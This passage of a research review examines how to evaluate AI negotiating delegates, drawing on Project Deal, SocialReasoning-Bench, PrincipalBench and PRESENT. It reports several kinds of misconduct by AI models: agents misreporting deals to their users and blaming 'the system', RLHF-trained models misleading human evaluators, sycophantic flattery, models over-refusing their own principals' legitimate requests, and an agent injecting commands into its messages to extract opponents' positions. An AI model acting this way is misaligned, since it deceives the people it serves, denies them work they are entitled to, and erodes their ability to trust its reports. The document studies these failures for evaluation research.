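The participants were also employees of the company that makes Claude. They might be better than most people at spotting a weak model, or more inclined to be pleased with any of Claude's work. They were broadly satisfied, most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. Both models spared them the work of selling, which would raise everyone's ratings without helping them tell the models apart.

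The delegates were good at some of the things their principals could see. One employee, Rowan, asked for a delegate that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. If he enjoyed reading the listings, he could reasonably count that in his rating of the service, but an evaluator could not infer from it whether he paid too much for the bicycle.

### A weaker delegate and a disloyal one

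Opus and Haiku differed in capability, but both had instructions to serve their principals, and neither was given a reason to favour the other side. The experiment therefore did not directly test whether people would recognise a disloyal delegate, though some of its findings are relevant to that question.

Judging by price alone, a principal is as likely to notice a disloyal delegate as a weak one if both lose the same amount. Satisfaction ratings gave only a faint indication of a capability gap worth an eighth of the price, so there is little reason to expect them to expose a delegate that disloyally gave away that much on ordinary household goods.

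A disloyal delegate could also be harder to detect than a weak one. A weak delegate loses money wherever the bargaining is difficult, including on goods whose price the principal knows. A capable but disloyal delegate could get excellent prices on those goods and concede only on things she can't easily value, such as handmade art or an old ruby. It could also write a misleading report, which no delegate in Project Deal had the chance to do. In conversation, the principal may notice that a weak model misunderstands its instructions, but a disloyal model can be as articulate as a loyal one.

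On the other hand, disloyalty may leave a pattern that a principal with many sales could notice, such as the same buyer repeatedly getting bargains, even if each price looked reasonable. She might also react much more strongly to learning that her delegate had worked for somebody else than to learning that it was a cheaper model. The seller of the folding bicycle would lose the same $27 either way, but only disloyalty would give her reason to distrust everything else the delegate had done for her. She would have to find out first, though, and Project Deal suggests that she usually won't be able to tell from the price.

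Losses outside the experiment might also be much larger. If a delegate sold a $300,000 house for $200,000, the owner would probably question the sale. Project Deal does not show how large a loss must be before people question it.

### Why people preferred an adviser

Project Deal's participants couldn't intervene once their delegates had started. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how people use an AI negotiator when they have a choice. They recruited people online to play a bargaining game in groups of three, and 243 completed it.

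Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours. The players take turns to propose a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline it. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players keep whatever value they have added to their chips. The researchers know all the private values, so they can calculate the largest total gain possible and score each group by the share of it that the group achieved.

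Everyone played three games, in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. An *Advisor* suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A *Coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted. A *Delegate* made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On every turn the player could also ignore the AI and move alone. By design, the instructions did not mention that groups of AI players did better than human groups in simulations.

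| Kind of help | Share who would choose it again | Change in group score compared with no AI | *p*, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | +0.006 | 0.888 |
| Coach | 15.2% | +0.026 | 0.506 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +0.084 | 0.033 |
| None | 21.4% | | |

Groups without AI scored 0.537, and access to a Delegate raised the score by about 16%. Access to an Advisor barely changed the score, but more than twice as many people preferred the Advisor as preferred the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues call this a "preference-performance misalignment".

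The effect on performance is uncertain. When the researchers correct for having made three comparisons with groups that had no AI, the *p*-value for the Delegate rises from 0.033 to 0.10. The groups without AI also come from an earlier study, with the same rules and pay but different people. Comparing the Delegate games with the Advisor games avoids that problem, because the same people played both. The difference between them is 0.078, which I roughly calculate from the spread of the groups' scores to be a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real.

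It is less clear that the participants were wrong about their own interests. The 0.084 is a gain for a group of three. Each person's average gain was 0.028 from Delegate access (*p* = 0.067) and 0.002 from Advisor access. Players received a bonus, equal to their average gain, which averaged $4.50, and having a Delegate rather than an Advisor available was worth about 60 cents a game. Somebody who likes to make her own decisions could reasonably give up that amount to do so.

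Even a participant who chose between Delegate and Advisor purely by her own earnings would have had almost no evidence about which tended to earn more. Each person played one game of each kind, and earnings varied a great deal with the chip values, the other players and luck. The reported standard errors imply that a typical participant would have earned more in her Delegate game than in her Advisor game only about 55% of the time.

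Using the Delegate didn't clearly help the person who used it, either. In games that offered it, players who never delegated a proposal scored 0.218 on average, and those who did scored 0.201. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate improved the offers available to everyone, but note that better bargainers may have chosen not to use it. In either case, a player comparing scores within her own group wouldn't have seen a benefit from delegating.

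The reasons people gave for their preferences are the best evidence of misjudgement. Those who preferred the Advisor most often said that it was effective or improved their performance, while others mentioned wanting to stay in control. Another Google model classified these written answers, and the researchers checked its classifications. Access to the Advisor hardly improved results on average, so many of those who cited its effectiveness or their performance seem to have believed in a benefit they didn't get. The Advisor may still have helped some individuals, or helped with difficult decisions in ways that didn't improve results in a single game.

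Zhu and colleagues also asked participants how satisfied they were with their trading outcomes and, separately, with each assistant's advice or decisions. Those answers would be more direct evidence of how satisfaction relates to results than the question about which kind of help people would choose again, since a player may be pleased with her Delegate's trades and still want the final say next time. But the paper presents the answers only in charts and includes no test of whether the more satisfied players had earned more.

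The researchers attribute the Advisor's poor results to a "human filter". Players with an Advisor ignored it in about 45% of their proposals, and when they asked for a suggestion, they changed it 29% of the time. About 49% of these changes made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger. This explains only part of the difference between the Advisor and Delegate games. Accepted trades that started with the AI created nearly the same value in both (3.20 and 3.29). The gap was larger for trades that players proposed without any help (2.68 and 3.11), and changes to the AI's suggestions can't account for those. The model also took over ten seconds of a 60-second turn to reply, which left players with an Advisor less time to think.

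The preference for control is a problem for evaluators because it is legitimate. A principal is entitled to choose how much authority to hand over, and a faithful delegate respects that choice. She can reasonably rate an adviser highly because it leaves the decision to her, but her rating then mostly reflects who made the decision and would be similar if the adviser's suggestions were mediocre.

### When people judge their own work

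People can make this kind of error even when they are present and have a personal stake. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial of 16 experienced software developers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR randomly assigned whether the developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer with it. In a follow-up that METR described in 2026, newer tools probably did speed developers up, though METR couldn't measure by how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI. That doesn't change the gap between felt and measured speed in the original trial. Those developers did the work themselves and could have timed it, while a principal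 who delegates a negotiation has neither advantage. Still, the time estimates of 16 developers are only weak evidence of how well people judge a price.

### The principal's own instructions

A poor result may also come from the briefing, in which case it is weak evidence about the delegate. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that then bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with those of people negotiating with each other in the same setting. The agents' results were, if anything, more spread out than the people's, even though the agents used identical software. When the researchers matched the agents with different counterparties, the results varied systematically with who had written the instructions. This mattered at least as much as shared information or code, and often more.

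Project Deal seems to have had the opposite result. According to dgallitelli, about 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining, and Anthropic found no significant benefit from it. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices had started about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 (*p* = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others (*p* = 0.778).

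Anthropic infers that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but the data for buyers don't really support this. The same calculation as for satisfaction gives a 95% interval of about $3.30 less to $4.50 more for the effect of aggressive instructions on what buyers paid. That effect could therefore have been larger, in either direction, than the $2.45 buyers saved by having Opus.

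The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, a request to be aggressive, which Claude identified by reading the interviews. Imas, Lee and Misra looked at every difference between people's instructions. An asking price is also an instruction, and sellers who named higher prices got more for their goods, although they may have owned better goods.

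Suppose two people use the same delegate to sell similar bicycles. One tells it to ask for $90 and the other $60, and they get $75 and $55. The $20 difference isn't evidence that the delegate represented the second seller less faithfully, because she told it to ask for less. If she is disappointed, her own instructions are partly to blame, although a careful delegate might have told her that $60 was too low. An evaluator who compares delegates by their clients' results needs to either give every delegate the same instructions or, as in Project Deal, assign delegates to clients at random.

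## Tests with simulated principals that score results and conduct

Project Deal's delegates worked for real people, but the principals in Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, released in May 2026, are simulated. Each principal is a set of preferences that the delegate receives at the start. These principals don't rate anything, so the benchmark measures objective outcomes but not satisfaction.

### How SocialReasoning-Bench works

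In the calendar tasks, an AI assistant manages one person's calendar for a day, and another agent requests a meeting. The assistant is told how much its principal values each time slot. The requestor's values are the inverse, so the principal's best slot is the requestor's worst. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the requestor always asks first for a time when the principal is busy.

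Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a later paper from the same Microsoft laboratory, write the calendar score as a formula. If the principal's value for the agreed slot is *v*, and her values for the best and worst slots free on both calendars are *v*max and *v*min, then

score = (*v* − *v*min) / (*v*max − *v*min).

If the free slots are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to her, booking the middle one gives a score of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57.

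In the marketplace tasks, the delegate buys a single product and knows the most its principal would pay. The seller would accept less than this maximum but always asks for more at first, so a delegate that accepts the opening price gets a surplus share of 0.

According to Microsoft's *Generating data*, language models write the companies, employees, products, and buyer and seller profiles, and the software assigns each employee a preference for mornings or afternoons. No real person states a preference at any stage.

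The due-diligence score compares the assistant's actions with those of a fixed "reasonable-agent" policy, which represents a competent advocate. In the calendar example, this policy might check the calendar, propose the slot worth 0.9, refuse a conflicting time, and only then offer the slot worth 0.6. An assistant that did everything except propose the best slot would match three of the four actions and score 0.75. According to Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, a language model acts as the judge. By default the software uses the same model as judge and delegate, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should probably choose a separate judge.

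### Completed tasks and poor terms

Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The opponent was always a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash, and each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds.

All four models booked nearly every meeting and closed nearly every purchase. But in the marketplace their surplus shares were at or near zero, so they usually paid about the most their principals would accept. They did better at scheduling, though Microsoft describes the average result as below the midpoint.

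Microsoft ran each model with two sets of instructions. The basic set described only the model's role and tools, while the "defensive" set also told it to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome. The defensive instructions raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in the calendar setting and 0.12 in the marketplace. On a bargaining range of $60, a gain of 0.12 is worth $7.20. GPT-4.1's score barely changed in either setting.

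GPT-5.4 did better when told to, which suggests that its lower score under the basic instructions wasn't purely a lack of ability. The instructions that raised its score may also have taught it something, such as where to look for information. The remaining gap could reflect a limit on the model's ability or instructions that still didn't bring out its best work.

### Careful agents with bad results

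Microsoft counts an outcome score of at least 0.5 as good and a due-diligence score of at least 0.5 as diligent. In the marketplace tasks, GPT-4.1 was negligent (not diligent, with a poor result) 95% of the time. The other three models were ineffective (diligent, with a poor result) roughly 90% of the time. In the calendar tasks, GPT-4.1 was robust (diligent, with a good result) 63% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust 90% of the time.

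The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with an average below the midpoint. If 90% of Gemini's results were at least 0.5, its average must have been at least 0.45. Microsoft may have been describing an average across models, or results from different instructions.

GPT-4.1 worked carefully in most of the calendar tasks but carelessly in nearly all the purchases. "Negligent" therefore describes how it handled purchases rather than a general indifference to its principals.

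The poor marketplace results are also very weak evidence of disloyalty. None of the four models had instructions to favour the seller, yet all scored near zero, and a delegate secretly working for the seller could hardly have scored lower. As an invented example, suppose faithful delegates get a good result in 5% of such tasks and disloyal ones in 1%. A poor result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, and lowers an evaluator's probability of fidelity only from 0.50 to 0.49.

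The same floor limits Microsoft's tests with manipulative counterparties. Some counterparties followed scripted attacks, and others used odd strategies that a language model had drawn from Wikipedia articles. When the delegates did negotiate, calendar scores fell substantially for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, but marketplace scores stayed about as low as they were against ordinary sellers. Because the marketplace scores could hardly fall further, their stability doesn't show that the delegates resisted manipulation better there.

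An evaluator can learn more from a good result, at least about price. A buyer's delegate that captures nearly all the surplus can't have conceded much on price. But it may have lied to the seller, revealed the buyer's private information, or made promises the buyer never authorised.

### How much the scores depend on the set-up

Hua and colleagues used adapted versions of the same tasks and got very different marketplace results. They also trained a small 4-billion-parameter model separately for each task.

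| Model | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 0.301 | 0.174 |
| Small model, trained for that task | 0.540 | 0.838 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.673 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.643 | 0.727 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.702 | 0.985 |

GPT-4.1 captured four fifths of the surplus in this marketplace but almost none in the May one. The difference presumably comes from the sellers, the instructions or some other part of the set-up. The May result came from one simulated market, so it wasn't enough to show that GPT-4.1 can't or won't bargain.

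The training results are a reason to blame missing skills rather than bad faith. A delegate that opens at the buyer's target price has no room to concede without missing it, however loyal it is. Before training, 3% of the small model's opening offers as a buyer were below its target price. After training that rewarded only its score at the end of each negotiation, 78% were.

Gains on one task also didn't reliably carry over to others. Training on calendars lowered the small model's score from 0.318 to 0.167 in a price-haggling game and from 0.479 to 0.311 in a job-contract game. If the training had made the model more loyal in general, we would expect these scores to rise, or at least not to fall so far.

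In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which AI buyers and sellers agreed on the quantity and price of a supply contract. When the same model played both sides, buyers took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. If surplus share measured loyalty, Qwen would be much more loyal to buyers than to sellers, although it was instructed to serve whichever side it represented.

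The principal's configuration mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient to be, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation in how the surplus was divided that their design could explain. The opponent also affected the division. When leading models from two providers faced each other, swapping their buyer and seller roles changed it by 7 to 18 percentage points.

Deals that are worse than no deal seem to be mainly a sign of low capability rather than disloyalty, even though no principal would want them. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

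### What the value function leaves out

SocialReasoning-Bench gives the delegate its principal's values, so it can't test whether the delegate would find out what she wants. Microsoft suggests that a real assistant could ask the user or infer her preferences from past calendars. Either method could get her preferences badly wrong, and the delegate would then diligently pursue the wrong goal.

The designers also decide what counts as a good result. Microsoft makes scheduling a contest by giving the two sides opposite preferences. In *CalBench* (2026), agents cooperate to find times that disturb existing commitments as little as possible. An assistant that gives up its principal's favourite slot so that nobody else has to reschedule could do well on CalBench and badly on Microsoft's test.

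How well an agent serves its principal also depends on how much the principal minds waiting. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreements worth 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, but they took about three rounds, where theoretically ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. With a penalty for delay, the extra rounds reduced that surplus by 21 to 34%.

Microsoft scores its calendar tasks the same way whether the meeting request comes from a stranger, a vendor, a client, a manager, a colleague or a direct report. An assistant that gives the principal's manager her preferred time gets a 0 if that is the principal's worst slot, even though a sensible employee might want the assistant to do this. Microsoft acknowledges the problem, giving the example that it may be unwise to push a senior executive too hard.

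The scale also has limitations unrelated to preferences. In Hua and colleagues' version, a delegate that pays more than the principal's limit scores zero, the same as one that walks away, even though only the first has exceeded its authority and left the principal worse off.

Scores are also hard to compare between negotiations, because some leave much more room for a good result than others. For games with several issues, Hua and colleagues adjust each score against a reference deal that is efficient and reasonably fair. Under their formula, a raw score of 0.6 becomes about 0.73 if the reference deal is worth 0.4 to the side being scored, but only 0.35 if it is worth 0.8. The adjustment seems reasonable, but it builds the researchers' idea of fairness into the measure of how well a delegate did.

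The designers also chose the reasonable-agent policy. Its late concessions are sensible for a single purchase from a stranger. A delegate that conceded early to win a buyer's trust would lose points for departing from the policy, even if the concession led to a better deal.

The marketplace results raise a more basic doubt about whether the policy works. Three models were diligent by Microsoft's standard in about 90% of tasks but got almost none of the surplus. The standard requires a match with the policy in only half of the decisions, so the models may have followed the policy in most steps but not the decisive one. Or the policy itself may do badly against these sellers. Letting the policy negotiate by itself would help to settle this, because a poor score would suggest that "diligent but ineffective" describes the policy as much as the models.

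### Scoring loyalty from conduct

Microsoft presents its outcome and diligence scores together as a measure of the duty of care. *AI Agents are not ready* counts care as only one of an agent's four duties under American agency law. A delegate could get perfect scores for both outcome and diligence and still give its principal a false report. Pan and colleagues found no relation between an agent's misreporting and its payout.

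Li and Shi score loyalty from what the delegate says and writes, regardless of the price it gets. Their test, PrincipalBench, covers six kinds of failure. A delegate can reveal a fact it was told to withhold, give in to pressure, hint that the principal is eager to settle, put a concession into a document such as a sales listing, or mishandle another person's confidential information. It can also refuse a legitimate request, often one from its own principal. Li and Shi included this last failure so that a delegate couldn't score well by refusing everything.

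This approach can catch a breach that an outcome score would miss. Suppose the delegate selling the bicycle tells the buyer that its principal would accept $40, but the buyer is in a hurry and pays $65 anyway. The price looks fine, but the delegate disclosed something it should have kept private.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 core scenarios, each under three sets of instructions. A program searched the conversations for the withheld facts, and language models judged whether the delegate had harmed its principal. Nine models harmed the principal in fewer than 20% of cases. The harm rates for the other four were 46% for GLM-4.6, 54% for GPT-5-mini, 71% for GPT-5 and 75% for Qwen3.5-27B.

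GPT-5's 71% harm rate includes refusals of legitimate requests as well as leaks of private facts, so it does not mean the model betrayed its principals that often. The three models with the highest harm rates refused legitimate requests in 67% of cases and leaked private facts in 3%, while the nine with the lowest rates refused in 14% and leaked in 12%. A principal with secrets to protect might reasonably prefer a model from the group with higher harm rates, though one who needs the work done would not.

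Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for loyal conduct. One requires the delegate to treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger, and another to keep its offers strictly inside the principal's private limit. With these rules, the harm rate of one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 25% to 12%. But in a separate set of 12 scenarios, a delegate with the rules mistook its own principal for the adversary in nine and refused to help her. Labelling each message with its speaker reduced the number of these failures to three.

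Li and Shi argue that leaking and refusing trade off against each other, since none of the training methods they tried reduced both to a low level. They tested fairly small models, so larger ones might do better. But they cite a similar trade-off from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Training meant to make the previous version better at business and harder to exploit had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Removing that training made the model more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. If this is typical, a developer who trains delegates to get better deals should check separately whether the delegates have become less candid.

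Conduct scores have their own weaknesses. Three judge models agreed perfectly on 60 conversations, but Li and Shi had chosen clear-cut ones. On the borderline conversations of a small model that Li and Shi had trained, two judges agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The counterparties were language models, and a person might apply pressure in ways that models don't. Li and Shi also didn't test whether the models with high refusal rates refuse too much in ordinary conversations, which have no counterparty.

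Even when nobody disputes that a delegate leaked information, the reason may be unclear. Hua and colleagues suggest that training an assistant to be friendly and open can make it a poor delegate, because it behaves the same way towards the other side. Such a delegate fails to put its principal first, even though it isn't secretly working for anyone else, and she has good reason to count that against its fidelity.

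*Loyal Agents* (2026) introduces a much larger test, with 10,298 samples. It covers bargaining as well as attempts to steer the delegate's financial advice or shopping recommendations. It also counts harm to the principal's procedural rights and to the soundness of her decisions, which a surplus share would not measure.

### Ratings by the other side

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, measured subjective value as well as results. In a competition led from MIT, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a tenancy, a job and the sale of a chair. Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812.

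Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and dominance (being assertive and competitive). One of the researchers checked a sample of these ratings.

| Measure | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart's subjective value | Higher | No significant difference |
| Deals reached | More | No significant difference |
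| Own points when they reached a deal | Fewer | More |

In the negotiations with several issues, warmer agents got worse terms in each deal but earned more points overall because they reached more deals. In a hypothetical case, an agent that settles 80% of its negotiations for 50 points each would average 40 points per negotiation, while a tougher one that settles 60% for 60 points each would average 36. The tougher agent may still be the better delegate for a principal who has a good alternative to settling.

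The people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects, so the competition doesn't prove that warmth caused these differences.

The agent that claimed the most value planted commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for its counterparts' subjective value. The agent with the best combined performance, which prepared at length before bargaining, ranked in the top 7% for value claimed and the top 3% for subjective value. An agent can therefore bargain hard without offending the other side, at least when the other side is also an AI agent.

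The opposing AI agents gave the subjective-value ratings by answering the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan and colleagues wrote for people. No principal, human or simulated, rated a deal or a delegate, so the competition provides no evidence about principal satisfaction.

Vaccaro and colleagues defend the agents' ratings with data from 259 people who negotiated against the AI agents and filled in the same questionnaire. The ratings by people and agents correlated at 0.54, which the researchers take as evidence that their findings extend to people. But their chart has one point for each human participant. If the two scores for each point come from opposite sides of the same conversations, the correlation may show only that both sides rate pleasant conversations highly, not that an AI agent and a person would give the same negotiator similar ratings.

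The human data were also limited. The researchers estimated that they needed at least 100 negotiations per agent for a reliable ranking, but they had 1,550 in total, or about six for each of the 253 agents if spread evenly.

### Why a simulated rating can't replace a person's

A simulated principal's satisfaction is not evidence of human satisfaction. If a researcher asks a language model to play the bicycle seller, read the delegate's report and rate the sale from 1 to 7, the rating measures how that model responds to that prompt. The model has no bicycle and receives no money, and unless the researcher gives it a target price, it has none to compare with the $65.

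A simulated rating is useful for judging reports only if it changes as a person's would when the report changes and the deal stays the same. A rating could match the human average and still fail this test. For example, an account of hard bargaining might raise a model's rating more or less than a person's. The correlation of 0.54 is not evidence that simulated ratings pass, because it comes from people who took part in the negotiation themselves, whereas a principal has only read about it.

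In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026), two of the competition's organisers say the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones. They recommend treating results from negotiations between AI agents as "informative rather than interchangeable" with human results, and correcting them with smaller human samples. Simulated ratings could be useful in the same limited way, for example to choose which of fifty versions of a report to show real people.

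## Studies of reports that win approval without better results

A principal who wasn't there for the bargaining has to rate the deal partly on what her delegate tells her about it. Suppose the delegate sold the bicycle for $65, and the buyer remarked as he paid that he would have gone as high as $100. The delegate could send either of these reports:

- "I sold your bicycle for $65, which is $5 more than you hoped for."
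- "I sold your bicycle for $65. The buyer would have paid $100."

Both reports are true, but the principal would probably be pleased after the first and annoyed after the second. The second is more informative, because she can work out from it that she got 0.42 of the surplus, but it could also lead her to judge the delegate too harshly. Hardly any delegate would have got the full $100, so it is fairer to compare her result with the $85 that a better delegate would have got.

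### How a report can raise a rating

Choosing a flattering comparison is one of several ways to make a sale sound better than it was.

| What the delegate does | What it might write about the $65 sale |
|---|---|
| Chooses a flattering comparison | "I beat your target by $5." |
| Leaves out a better alternative | "The buyer has paid in full," with no mention of someone else's offer of $80 |
| Blames the market | "Few people are buying bicycles this month." |
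| Stresses its effort | "I held out through twenty messages." |
| States a falsehood | "He couldn't go any higher than $65." |

Only the last of these has to be false. The methods probably affect different ratings. A flattering comparison changes the standard by which she judges the price. The reference-point experiments suggest that this alone can change how satisfied people are with a deal they negotiated themselves. If the delegate blames the market, she may still be disappointed with the $65 but think nobody could have done better. Stressing effort could make her rate the delegate as loyal and hard-working even if she dislikes the price.

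### Misreporting to simulated users

PRESENT, Pan and colleagues' test of AI negotiators, gives the most direct evidence of how often delegates misinform the people they represent. The test consisted of 11,200 negotiations, 100 for each combination of seven games, eight models and two settings. The games included selling a bicycle, selling a car, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies. In one setting, both agents received their users' preferences in writing and worked alone. In the other, one agent had a user, played by a language model, who briefed it, answered its questions and had to approve the final deal.

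In 13.0% of the 5,600 negotiations in which the agent had a user, it misreported to that user at least once. It falsely claimed to have taken some action in 3.3% and pressed the user with unfounded urgency in 2.5%. The rates varied greatly between models.

| Model | Negotiations with misreporting | Gain in payout from having a user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.1% | 1.7% |
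| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4.9% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3% | 9.6% |

Without Haiku, the average would drop considerably, to about 8%. Haiku is also the model that got worse deals in Project Deal, where the researchers showed people the actual results. If Haiku had described its own deals to the people it represented, their ratings might have been even less informative.

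Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but the gain had little to do with misreporting. Haiku misreported the most and had the largest gain, but Qwen3.8 Flash gained almost as much with a tenth of the misreporting. The correlation between misreporting and payout was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

Outcome scores miss misreporting because they depend only on the final terms. Suppose two delegates each sell the bicycle for $65 to the buyer with the $100 limit. One describes the sale accurately, and the other claims that the buyer had reached his limit. Both get a surplus share of 0.42. Since misreporting is unrelated to payout, an evaluator also can't find it by looking for unusually good or bad deals. She has to compare the report with the record of the negotiation.

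In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, two players were dividing three books, two hats and a ball. The other side offered the user both hats. The user's agent reported an offer of both hats and the ball, worth 7 points to the user instead of 6, and the user told it to accept. The agent's private reasoning shows that it then noticed its mistake, but it told the user that it had negotiated for the ball and that "the system" was now asking for something different. The user refused the deal because the software had attached the real terms to the request for consent. Without them, the user might well have approved the deal and been pleased with it, wrongly believing that it included the ball.

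Other examples resemble the methods in the first table. One agent urged its user to buy by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another promised its user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and again blamed "the system". That user had not provoked this, since it answered every question with "I'll leave it to you". Agents misbehaved in some way towards such passive users in 8.6% of negotiations, and towards active users in 14.3%.

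Pan and colleagues also tried removing the consent step with four of the models, which cut misbehaviour towards users from 13.4% to 4.3%. They suggest that a request for consent is an important occasion for the agent to describe the deal, and so to misdescribe it. This would be a poor reason to stop asking principals for consent, since they would lose the power to refuse. It would probably be better for the software to state the terms, as it did in the hats example, although this would only correct a wrong price and not reveal an alternative the agent had left out.

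The other change let users read the whole negotiation, and the rate stayed about the same, at 13.9%. Making these agents' claims checkable didn't make them more accurate, although economists' disclosure theory assumes that sellers don't misstate checkable facts. Users who read the record could still catch the errors, but real users may not want to read it, because people use a delegate partly to avoid that work.

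The 13% figure depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as misreporting. Pan and colleagues compared the model's judgements with one researcher's labels for 20 negotiations, and the model scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. That is good agreement, but the sample was small. The figure also includes honest mistakes, some of which may have made an offer sound worse than it was.

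The experiments in PRESENT show that agents often misreport, but they did not measure anyone's satisfaction with the reports. The simulated users only gave or refused consent, and no person read the reports. The evidence that people reward pleasing or convincing accounts comes from settings other than negotiation.

### Training on human approval

Developers often adjust language models using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, build an automatic score that predicts those judgements, and train the model to score highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

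They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could read the passage, then had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

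The researchers used two training scores for the questions. One imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, and the other imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They scored each program on whether it passed the two simplest tests, a check similar to the students' own.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Approval of wrong outputs | Evaluators' error rate |
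|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | Up 18.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of these cases, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. With the second training score, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

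Wen and colleagues found that the trained models, though nobody had instructed them to mislead, picked out or invented supporting evidence and argued consistently for wrong answers. The models' programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

In the invented case used to explain likelihood ratios, persuasive reports raised satisfaction among badly served principals from 70% to 85%. That 15-point rise is only loosely comparable to the 18 to 24 points in this study. The study's evaluators judged whether an answer was right, while a principal rates how she feels about a deal. The evaluators had little time but could consult the source, whereas a principal can take as long as she likes over a report but usually has no record to check it against. The models were also small and are now old, so the study is better evidence that training on approval can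 have this effect than of how large the effect would be for a current delegate.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company began withdrawing the update within days of its release.

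Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user data were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. If a company trained delegates on principals' ratings and then used ratings to choose which version to release, the second set of ratings wouldn't be an independent check on the first, and the company could make the same mistake twice.

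OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have together caused the problem. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift but gives no figures. The episode shows how ratings can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show how badly they would mislead a developer about prices, because no one was negotiating a deal.

### Flattering the person who gives the rating

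In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how people rate sycophantic answers in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI-written reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds.

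Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the size of the effect on ratings in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They rated their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, and were about a point more convinced that they had been right in the conflict. They also trusted the model's capability and integrity 8 to 9% more. Sycophancy therefore affected several judgements that a survey might try to measure separately.

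The participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They called the sycophantic model objective or unbiased about as often as other participants said the same of the model that disagreed with them.

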